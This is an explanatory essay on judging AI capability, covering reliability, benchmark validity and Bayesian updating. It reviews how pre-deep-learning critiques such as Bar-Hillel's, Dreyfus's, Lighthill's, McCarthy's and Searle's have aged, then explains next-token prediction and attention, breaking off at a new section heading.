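# How observers revise their views of what AI can do, and how criticisms of narrow AI have aged

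## What are people judging when they judge what AI can do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes a thinking person. The name comes from the organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, who conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. People have disagreed ever since about how far machines have got. Critics said the early programs each did one task, broke down outside it and lacked common sense. Later systems have done many of the things those critics thought out of reach, but they still fail in some of the ways the critics described. Anyone with a view about AI has had to decide, more than once, whether a new result should change it. People who argue about that decision often use the same words but are judging different things.

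### The systems

A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising faces. The term describes a system's range, not how it works, so a hand-written chess program and a neural network that only sorts film reviews into positive and negative are both narrow.

Symbolic AI, the dominant method until the 1980s, applies hand-written rules to explicit symbols that stand for objects, events or relations. Two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, claimed in 1976 that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

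Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. It has dominated AI since about 2012, when a network called AlexNet clearly beat older techniques in an image-recognition competition. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, which training adjusts example by example until the outputs improve. Nobody writes the rules a model follows, and Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt, describes such models as "grown, not programmed". Engineers can inspect every number in a model but still cannot tell from them how it will behave.

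A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Most are now transformers, a 2017 design that processes a whole passage at once and represents each word according to its context, so "bat" can be represented as sports equipment rather than an animal when "baseball" came earlier. Developers could train this design on huge amounts of unlabelled text, and to general surprise the resulting models handled a vast range of tasks. After this initial training, developers train the models further to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer, and to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering.

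### Capability, reliability and understanding

Suppose a model books a flight correctly four times out of five. Two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it can book flights, because one may be judging its capability and the other its reliability. Capability is what a system can do under good conditions, and this model is capable of booking flights. Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a task it is capable of, and few travellers would accept 80%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 99.97% (1 − 0.2⁵), while the chance that all five succeed is 33% (0.8⁵).

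Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to break reliability down further. They ask whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it handles rewording and faults, whether its confidence matches its success, and how bad its failures are. To measure consistency, they take the share *p* of runs that succeed on each task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both are 50% accurate, but a user can plan around the first agent's failures.

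Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on a set of general-assistant tasks, although the newest models did break fewer rules and judge their own chances of success better. As the researchers concede, two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, are limited evidence for a claim about the whole industry. I would not rely on the exact size of the gap, but accuracy and reliability can clearly improve at different rates.

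Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone can do in favourable conditions, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. As an extreme example, *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a paper on human learning, points out that blocking a person's view of a page does not show that the person cannot read. According to work reviewed in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, extra demands in a test can similarly hide what a model can do.

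Understanding is harder to define, and Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) admit in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that the humanlike kind has no rigorous definition. They tie it to concepts, meaning internal models of things, situations and causes that let people generalise to new cases, consider what would have happened otherwise, and explain themselves. A system might reach many of the same answers through correlations among words. They leave open whether the difference would still matter if those correlations did everything that concepts do.

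One small dispute shows how hard it is to judge a model's understanding from its answers. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could pass. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the model often answered as if the person still believed the label. But Pi and colleagues later found, as Keller and Eisenmann report, that many such errors disappeared once the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. The model might have failed because it had a poor grasp of belief or because it didn't infer that the person could see the popcorn.

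### What a benchmark score shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Strictly, a score is the share of those tasks that a particular model, in a particular set-up, completed in a form the rule accepts. Most readers and most researchers want to conclude more than that. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if these were the capability itself.

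The further step needs what psychologists call construct validity, which means that the score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Of the articles behind these benchmarks, 53.4% offered evidence of validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

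Scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. A school exam that forbids calculators uses small numbers, so a model's mark on it is a poor guide to its arithmetic on large ones. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. A strict answer format can lower a score because models can get the format itself wrong, and about a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a structured format. Scores can still be useful. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but they are doubtful about treating the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

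### Criticisms of a system, of a method and of any machine

Some criticisms concern a single system. BERT, a language model from 2018, came close to human performance on a test that asks which of two statements fits a given argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to give away the right answer. When they altered the test to remove those cues, BERT dropped to roughly random guessing. Checking a criticism like this requires more testing of the same system. A better model released later does not make the criticism of BERT false, and whether that model has the same weakness cannot be inferred from BERT's failure and has to be checked with its own altered test.

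Other criticisms concern a method, so later systems built with that method are relevant evidence. Mitchell and Krakauer quote one from a 2022 essay by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". If a critic names a task that no system built with the method can do, a single genuine success on that task refutes the claim. Failures support the claim more slowly, since a larger system might succeed, but they are stronger evidence when they persist despite big increases in data and computing power.

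Such claims are hard to test for two reasons. "Approximate human intelligence" is too vague for anyone to say when it has happened, and the method being criticized also changes. Many leading models now process images and sound as well as text, so a success by one of them doesn't refute the claim about "language alone", though that claim matters less if nobody builds systems that way any more.

The most sweeping criticisms apply to any possible machine. Some stem from the idea of a category error. On this view, a language model can use the word "tickle", but it has never felt a tickle and is the wrong sort of thing to understand the word. Mitchell and Krakauer discuss this argument as it applies to language models. A critic who believes that understanding requires a living body, and that no machine could have one, extends the argument to every machine.

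A critic who says machines lack understanding can accept that a machine performs flawlessly and still hold that view, so no benchmark score can answer the criticism. Answering it takes an argument about what understanding requires and whether a machine could ever meet that requirement. Sometimes the critic also predicts that no machine will ever do some particular thing. A machine that does it refutes the prediction but not the rest of the argument.

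Specialists disagree on such questions as much as anyone else. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 51% of the 480 who answered agreed that some model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in a non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Much of that split is probably over what "understand" means, which more test results would not settle.

A lot of confusion comes from mixing up these claims. This happens when a critic sees one program misread a sentence and concludes that neural networks cannot read, or when an enthusiast answers an argument about the nature of understanding by citing an exam result.

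### How far should a result move someone?

Updating means changing one's degree of belief in the light of evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

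The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% probability, or odds of 1:4, that a method is general, meaning that systems built with it can handle tasks nobody trained them for. A system built with the method then passes an unfamiliar kind of test, which it had a 60% chance of passing if the method is general and a 10% chance if it is not. Because the pass is six times as likely if the method is general, the observer should multiply the odds by six, which gives 6:4, or a probability of 60%.

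The same result is weaker evidence if the observer suspects contamination. Say there is an even chance that the questions leaked into the training data, and that a leak gives any system a 90% chance of passing. The overall chance of a pass is then 75% if the method is general (halfway between 60% and 90%) and 50% if it is not (halfway between 10% and 90%). The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, so the odds become 1.5:4, which puts the probability that the method is general at 27%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence bears on a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and one such assumption here is that the questions did not leak.

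Weak evidence adds up, because the ratios of independent results multiply. Three successes at 1.5 each give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which takes the observer from 20% to 46%. This calculation depends on the tests being independent. If a single leak would have exposed all three tests, the same assumptions give a combined ratio of only about 1.3, and the observer ends at 24%. That is lower than after one success, because three passes in a row are a sign of a leak. *The importance of being conservative*, a paper on human probability judgement, proves more generally that people who ignore the dependence between pieces of evidence are likely to end up with odds that are too extreme.

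### Four errors, and one thing that is not an error

Now suppose the test was clean, so the observer should be at 60%. They could still miss that figure because they haven't seen the evidence. Say they last tried an AI system two years ago, never hear about the result and stay at 20%. Their reasoning may still be sound.

Another observer hears about the result and agrees that it is six times more likely if the method is general than if it isn't, but raises their probability that the method is general only to 35%. This increase is too small. Psychologists call this error conservatism, and Phillips and Edwards (1966) found it in laboratory experiments, reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*.

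Explaining the evidence away looks similar from outside, but the fault lies in the likelihood ratio. The observer insists, with no particular reason to think so, that the questions must have leaked, or decides after the system passes that the test never measured generality. The AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, can work this way. The honest doubter at 27% had grounds for suspicion that did not depend on disliking the result, and can say what would remove it. If the testers write new questions, keep them private and the system passes again, the honest doubter revises the estimate. Someone who keeps finding new reasons not to is explaining the evidence away.

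Observers can also make the opposite mistake and revise their views too far. An observer who jumps from 20% to 95% after one success is treating that success as 76 times more likely if the method is general than if it isn't. People can easily overshoot by forgetting the starting odds and reading "six times likelier" as odds of 6:1, or 86%. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a starker example, in which a condition affects one person in 15,000 and a physical sign is ten times more likely in people who have it. A person with the sign still has only about a one in 1,500 chance of having the condition.

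Observers can reasonably keep the same view after seeing a new result. A result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and many impressive results don't meet this condition for the claim in question. For example, a chess program's record score is no evidence about whether language models can plan a week's work. Even when a result is relevant, the change it justifies may be hard to notice. An observer who was already 95% confident should move to 99% after the clean success above, but would sound just as confident as before in conversation. Someone who objects to machine understanding in principle can also ignore the score without being illogical. To show that a person has updated badly, one has to know what they believed beforehand, what evidence they saw, and how likely they would have thought that evidence was if their view were wrong.

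## What did critics say about AI before deep learning, and were they right at the time?

Early critics of AI usually named the programs they had in mind and gave their reasons, so their claims can still be checked against what those programs did. Most of them were criticizing symbolic AI, and their descriptions of its limits were largely accurate. They were less reliable when they concluded that no program could ever do what the existing ones couldn't.

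### The box in the pen

Machine translation was an early and expensive hope. In a survey of the field, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on the problem, cited an estimate that American groups spent about $1.5 million on it in 1958 and employed roughly 150 people (Bar-Hillel, 1960). Their programs looked words up in a dictionary and used grammar and neighbouring words to choose between meanings. Bar-Hillel thought it was a mistake to aim for fully automatic, high-quality translation, and he explained why in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

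Bar-Hillel's example is a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." To translate this into most languages, a translator has to know whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen, which any reader of English knows at once. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that a machine could settle such cases by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that more words are enough only for a reader who already understands them. People choose the playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and neither the story nor the dictionary contains that information.

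Bar-Hillel's colleagues answered that the machine could be given the missing knowledge. He thought this hopeless because it would take a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. He accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones at the right moment.

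Bar-Hillel's critique was correct about the programs of 1960. Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, agreed with its main outlines, though he called it "acid" (Oettinger, 1963). The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in a 1966 review that the money had produced very little of use. Bar-Hillel's practical advice was modest. He admitted that sentences like his example might not occur even once in a scientific article. But as long as they sometimes did, a human editor would have to check the output, and he wanted researchers to design for that editor instead of waiting for a perfect machine.

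Bar-Hillel was less careful about the future. Within a few pages in 1960, he wrote both that "no existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning of "pen" and that the goal was out of reach "for the foreseeable future". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified people, even for technical texts. His argument supports only the weakest of these three claims, the one about the foreseeable future. It shows that a translation program needs facts about the world and that nobody in 1960 knew how to write them all down. It doesn't cover a program that learns such facts from enormous amounts of text, which is roughly how language models came to handle sentences like his.

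### Dreyfus, chess and the limits of rules

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, brought in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the AI work that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led there. He got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND (Brey, 2001). Hubert Dreyfus's scathing report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in nearly every case found an early success followed by a stall.

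Many of the early results were embarrassing. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the chess program he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook using rules of thumb that they believed resembled human thinking. Hao Wang's program, which was not designed to imitate human thinking, proved all 52 in under five minutes.

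Dreyfus believed these programs stalled because people process information in ways the programs did not. A chess player "notices" an undefended rook before calculating anything. According to Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves, a player considers fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus thought a vague awareness of the whole board drew the player's attention to the rook. He added that people can tell the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones, and can leave a word or a situation partly ambiguous until they need to be more exact.

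Dreyfus's best argument concerns betting on horses. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past results, and Dreyfus accepted that a machine restricted to these facts might beat the average handicapper. But sometimes it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine can't check every fact that might be relevant, because it would never finish, but if it works from a fixed list it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Chess doesn't have this problem, because its rules fix in advance everything that can matter.

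In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and AI researchers were delighted. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of his day. That is a fair defense of his remark that no program could play even amateur chess, which seems to have been true in 1965 and was out of date within two years. But he had also argued that chess programs using rules of thumb would face a fundamental limit, because the danger to a piece depends on the whole position. One amateur's loss hardly tests that claim. Dreyfus had also treated a few years of stalled progress as evidence that the limit was near, and the loss should have shown him and his readers that this evidence was weak.

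Seymour Papert of MIT replied more seriously in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a 1968 essay now on the website Daily Papert. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that none could. The charge is fair for some passages. In others, Dreyfus was more cautious and wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get.

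His 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on-off switches, and the psychological one is that the mind processes pieces of information by following formal rules. Both concern people, so a machine might succeed in some other way even if both are false. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can describe whatever people do well enough for a machine to reproduce it, whether or not people follow those rules, just as equations can describe a planet's orbit although the planet doesn't solve them. The ontological assumption is that the world divides into separate facts, each of which can be stated without reference to the situation. Symbolic AI needed the last two assumptions to be at least approximately true. The horse race is evidence against them, but it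 shows only that nobody had a workable list of the relevant facts, not that no set of rules could do the job.

### Saying what does not change

Some of the most lasting criticisms came from people who were building symbolic AI. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that could plan by logical deduction from descriptions of a situation and the effects of each action. In 1969 they described an obstacle, now known as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: an object has the new colour after someone paints it, and the new position after someone moves it.

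If the program paints a box red and then moves it to the hall, it can't deduce that the box is still red, because neither rule specifies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer can add that rule, but then needs another for almost every pairing of an action with a property it doesn't affect. With 100 actions and 50 properties, there are 5,000 pairings, and in nearly all of them the lack of effect is too obvious for a person to mention.

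McCarthy and Hayes encountered the difficulty in an example about planning a phone call, which the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE 676, Fall 2001* (2001) give in full. The caller has a phone, the other person's number is in the phone book, and that person is at home. The caller looks up the number and dials it. It doesn't follow that they will have a conversation, because no premise guarantees that the caller still has the phone after the lookup, or that the other person is still at home.

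This was a real defect of the logic McCarthy and Hayes were using, and it affected anyone else who described a changing world in the same way. Logicians later dealt with much of the technical problem by finding compact ways to state the default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Philosophers used the same name for a harder question, which is how any thinker knows which of its beliefs a new event affects without checking them all. That question is close to Dreyfus's point about the horse race, and a better logic doesn't answer it by itself. McCarthy and Hayes presented the original problem as work for themselves and didn't claim that machines couldn't overcome it.

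### The combinatorial explosion

The British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI before it funded more research. His survey appeared with several specialists' replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), the *Lighthill Report*. He singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of items a program has to consider.

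A search tree shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a chess player always has 30 legal moves and a computer can examine a million positions per second. The program lists every move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on.

| Turns ahead, counting both players | Positions at that depth | Time to examine them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
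| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

Two more turns multiply the work by 900, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two turns further in the same time. Lighthill reported that researchers in automatic theorem proving had also found that this kind of growth cancelled out the gains from faster machines.

A chess program can make the search manageable by ignoring most of the tree. If it examines only the five most promising moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining 9.8 million positions, which takes about ten seconds. But the program needs a way to decide which moves are promising. Newell once suggested that a chess program should occasionally look for queen sacrifices at random, and Dreyfus objected that a good player looks for them when the position calls for it. In the programs Lighthill studied,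 people supplied the guidance. The chess programs scored positions with a formula that their programmers had based on human experience of the game. By 1972 the best of them played like an experienced English county club player, and masters still beat them easily. Lighthill credited that modest success mostly to human skill in constructing the formula.

Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded when their developers had built in a lot of knowledge about one subject, and that general-purpose programs had always been disappointing. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, did relatively well because its developers had studied that one problem in great detail. Lighthill also admired Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. But he noted that a large computer was only just sufficient to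 keep up a slow conversation about this tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the methods to a much wider one.

Many people objected to Lighthill's report. In the same volume, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the general research that Lighthill most wanted to drop, arguing that the practical and biological work could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill referred to no specific papers. The report still led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

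Lighthill was mostly right about the programs themselves, and he was careful about dates. He reported a general view that no broad system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would arrive in the twentieth century, and declined to speculate beyond that. He also considered learning, and wrote that speech programs could learn from new speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits, which was the state of the art. However, the combinatorial explosion is an argument against searching without good guidance, but it doesn't show that the guidance must always come from a person.

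### Programs with flattering names

Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, thought his colleagues were misleading one another with the labels they gave their code. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he called such labels wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed proving. The essay *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his remedy, which was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it does part of what understanding does. One of his targets was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program for solving formal puzzles. It had excited people for years, largely because of its name, he thought.

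McDermott also mocked researchers who describe what is wrong with version one of a program and then behave as if version two already existed. Ireson-Paine notes in a summary of the paper that McDermott confessed to all of these faults. McDermott was criticising researchers' habits and did not claim any limit on what machines could do. His renaming test doesn't depend on how a program works, so it applies to any system whose makers describe it in human terms.

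### MYCIN and the patient with cholera

By the 1980s the most successful symbolic programs were expert systems, which applied rules gathered from specialists to one narrow field. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms and test results and then recommended antibiotics. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action, which the program carried out whenever the facts so far matched the pattern.

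McCarthy (1984) reported in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians when doctors used it as intended, and that it matched experts in bacterial disease who had to work in the same question-and-answer format. He nevertheless called MYCIN and similar systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually failed to detect their own limits.

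His example is a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. MYCIN had no representation of death, doctors or hospitals. It also had no information on Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. Anyone who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response".

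Adding rules about more diseases could not fill all these gaps. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN couldn't predict how a treatment would go, so it couldn't help a doctor who wanted to know when a patient could go home or what might go wrong with penicillin. He also doubted that rules like MYCIN's could represent everyday facts. Someone who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain why the dog is barking, whereas a rule ties the fact to a single procedure.

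McCarthy described MYCIN's limitation accurately and didn't exaggerate its consequences. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, so MYCIN could do reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and knew what it was for. In an earlier abstract, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), he had concluded more generally that until programs have some common sense of their own, a person must judge whether each one is usable in a given situation. He regarded common sense as the main unsolved problem of AI and had been working on it since 1958.

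### A room full of Chinese symbols

The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), supposed that a program did everything right, whereas the criticisms discussed so far all start from something that programs did badly. His immediate target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. The programs held outlines of familiar events, such as a visit to a restaurant, and used them to fill in what a story left out. If a story said that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some AI researchers took this to show that a machine could literally understand a story.

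Searle asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese symbols, none of which he can read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back the symbols it prescribes. Even if the rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

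The most common reply is that Searle is only part of a system (the man, the rulebook and the symbols) that understands Chinese as a whole, even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. His opponents then said that his head would contain a second system that understands Chinese, alongside the one that understands only English. The argument depends on whether that is possible or absurd, and philosophers have never settled the question.

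Searle's thought experiment greatly overstated the abilities of Schank's programs, none of which could have passed for a fluent speaker. This hardly matters to his argument, which he meant to apply to every possible program. He did not extend it to every possible machine, because he considered brains a kind of machine and thought an artificial device might also understand if it could do whatever brains do to produce understanding.

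At least one objection in principle to Schank's work was less stable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls a debate in which Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor attacked Schank's approach as a conceptual error from the start. By the end, Chomsky had conceded that Schank might turn out to be right about how people follow a conversation, which made the dispute about evidence again.

### Perception and movement

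Early researchers tended to assume that chess and logic were the hard part of intelligence because people find them hard. Lighthill had already heard evidence to the contrary from laboratories that built robots with cameras and arms. Their programs needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with obviously different shapes, even against a plain background, and their engineers were struggling to match the coordination an octopus can learn.

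In 1979 a camera-guided cart that Hans Moravec had programmed at Stanford took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that evolution had been improving animals' perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning was recent, and people found it difficult because they were not yet very good at it.

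In papers such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks of MIT argued that symbolic programs looked clever because their programmers had already done the difficult work. A program might contain the facts that people can sit on chairs and stand on them. But a camera delivers only a mass of light and dark, and a person had decided what counted as a chair and which of its properties mattered. Once the problem was in that form, the program's remaining work was mostly search. Brooks proposed starting with sensing instead, and built simple robots that reacted directly to their sensors and kept no detailed internal description of the world.

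Moravec and Brooks were right about the robots of the time, many of which worked only in rooms that researchers had specially prepared. Neither doubted that machines could overcome these limits. Moravec expected robots to match people within decades, and Brooks was promoting a rival way of building them. Brooks's own robots wandered about and avoided obstacles well, but he never showed that the same approach would lead to language or long-range planning.

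### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by bluffing. Contests modelled on Alan Turing's proposal, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, had rewarded programs for jokes and changes of subject. In 2011 Levesque proposed a multiple-choice test, which he described fully with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012).

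A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things already mentioned. Changing those words changes what the pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program that always picks the nearer noun, or always picks the subject, gets exactly one right. To get both right, a program seems to need to know that large things don't fit inside smaller ones. The schemas are named after Winograd, whose own example from the early 1970s concerned councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, advocated it.

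The designers ruled out pairs that could be solved by word associations. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant," for example, nobody has to think about the situation to know who "they" are, since pills are never pregnant. A schema also had to be so easy that an ordinary reader would hardly notice the ambiguity.

Bar-Hillel had come close to the same idea half a century earlier. He noted that a program which translates "pen" by its association with "inkstand" will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen". Programs had not improved much on this sort of sentence by the time of Levesque's proposal. In the first formal contest, in 2016, the best entry got 58% of the questions right. Levesque and his co-authors offered the schemas as a target, without saying that machines would always fail. They expected a program that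 reached it to need knowledge and reasoning, but language models later got high scores in a way that leaves some doubt about whether both are needed.

### What the criticisms have in common

In nearly all these programs, people had supplied the relevant knowledge in advance, one subject at a time. Programmers wrote a chess program's scoring formula, and specialists supplied MYCIN's rules. Pattern recognition worked the same way. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, two researchers whom Dreyfus quoted, wrote that a machine could get an adequate set of features to look for only from a human programmer. This knowledge didn't carry over to the next task, so a second task usually required a second program.

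It also explains why the programs failed so abruptly. A person at the edge of their expertise can usually draw on general knowledge, and often notices that the case is odd. MYCIN could do neither with cholera. Bar-Hillel had the same worry about specialised dictionaries. If a Russian word has one meaning in almost every chemistry paper, a program will also use that meaning in the rare paper where it is wrong, and the sentence may read so naturally that the human editor misses the error.

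The critics differed in the scope of their claims. McDermott, McCarthy, Moravec and Brooks were criticising existing programs or methods, and wanted better ones. Lighthill's forecast stopped at the year 2000. Bar-Hillel moved from claims about the foreseeable future to saying "never". Searle's conclusion covered all programs and Dreyfus's covered digital computers, but both allowed that a different kind of machine might succeed. So none of these critics argued that no machine could ever be intelligent, although people on both sides have often remembered Dreyfus and Searle as arguing this.

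Dreyfus was probably wrong to place the limit in digital computers themselves. He thought that progress on everyday, open-ended tasks would need computers "of an entirely different sort", perhaps more like the brain. Later he and his brother described two traditions in AI, one that took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, and another that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Most of his 1965 criticisms of computers apply to the first tradition, and the second turned out to work on ordinary digital machines.

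## What can language models do that earlier systems could not?

Unlike a symbolic program, a language model gets its knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, and can apply it to many different tasks. Karnofsky (2025) writes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about ten years ago, it was easy to name things that most people could do and AI systems could not, such as identifying an object in a picture or resolving a simple ambiguity. Benchmarks at that time mostly compared specialised systems with ordinary people, but they now more often compare general-purpose systems with experts. Researchers made this progress in several steps, each of which eased a different limit of narrow AI.

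### Predicting the next token

Suppose a web page continues Bar-Hillel's story about the toy box like this: "The box was in the pen. His mother lifted him over the rail." During training, a model processes the text as far as "over the" and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The correct answer is the next word on the page, "rail". The model's error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "rail". A probability of 2% gives a loss of −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. A probability of 50% gives about 0.7, and 100% gives zero.

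The training program then calculates, for each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters), whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

Earlier neural networks usually learned from labelled data. Before a network could learn to sort film reviews, for example, someone had to mark each one as positive or negative. Next-token prediction needs no labels, because the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and the text already contains the correct answer. A page of 500 tokens therefore provides about 500 training examples.

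To give "rail" a high probability, a model has to connect it with "pen", and "pen" with the child and his toys. The transformer makes such connections with a calculation called attention. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes three more vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. To update "pen", it compares the query for "pen" with the key of each token so far and gets a score for each. It turns the scores into weights, and then adds a mixture of the tokens' values, in those proportions, to the vector for "pen". The weight on token *j* is

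weight on *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the tokens so far

where *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ is the key of token *j*, and *d* is the length of these vectors. If the scores after division by √*d* were 2 for "toy", 1 for "box" and 0 for "the", and there were no other tokens, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The new vector for "pen" would then draw mostly on "toy", which makes a playpen likelier than a writing tool. A large model repeats this in dozens of layers, with many attention calculations side by side in each. Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to tell the model that toys are relevant to pens.

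Attention lets a language model use the neighbouring words, as Weaver had suggested. Training on a vast amount of text gives it a substitute for the knowledge Bar-Hillel found missing, at least for sentences like this one, without anyone having to write his universal encyclopedia.

### Why one objective produces many skills

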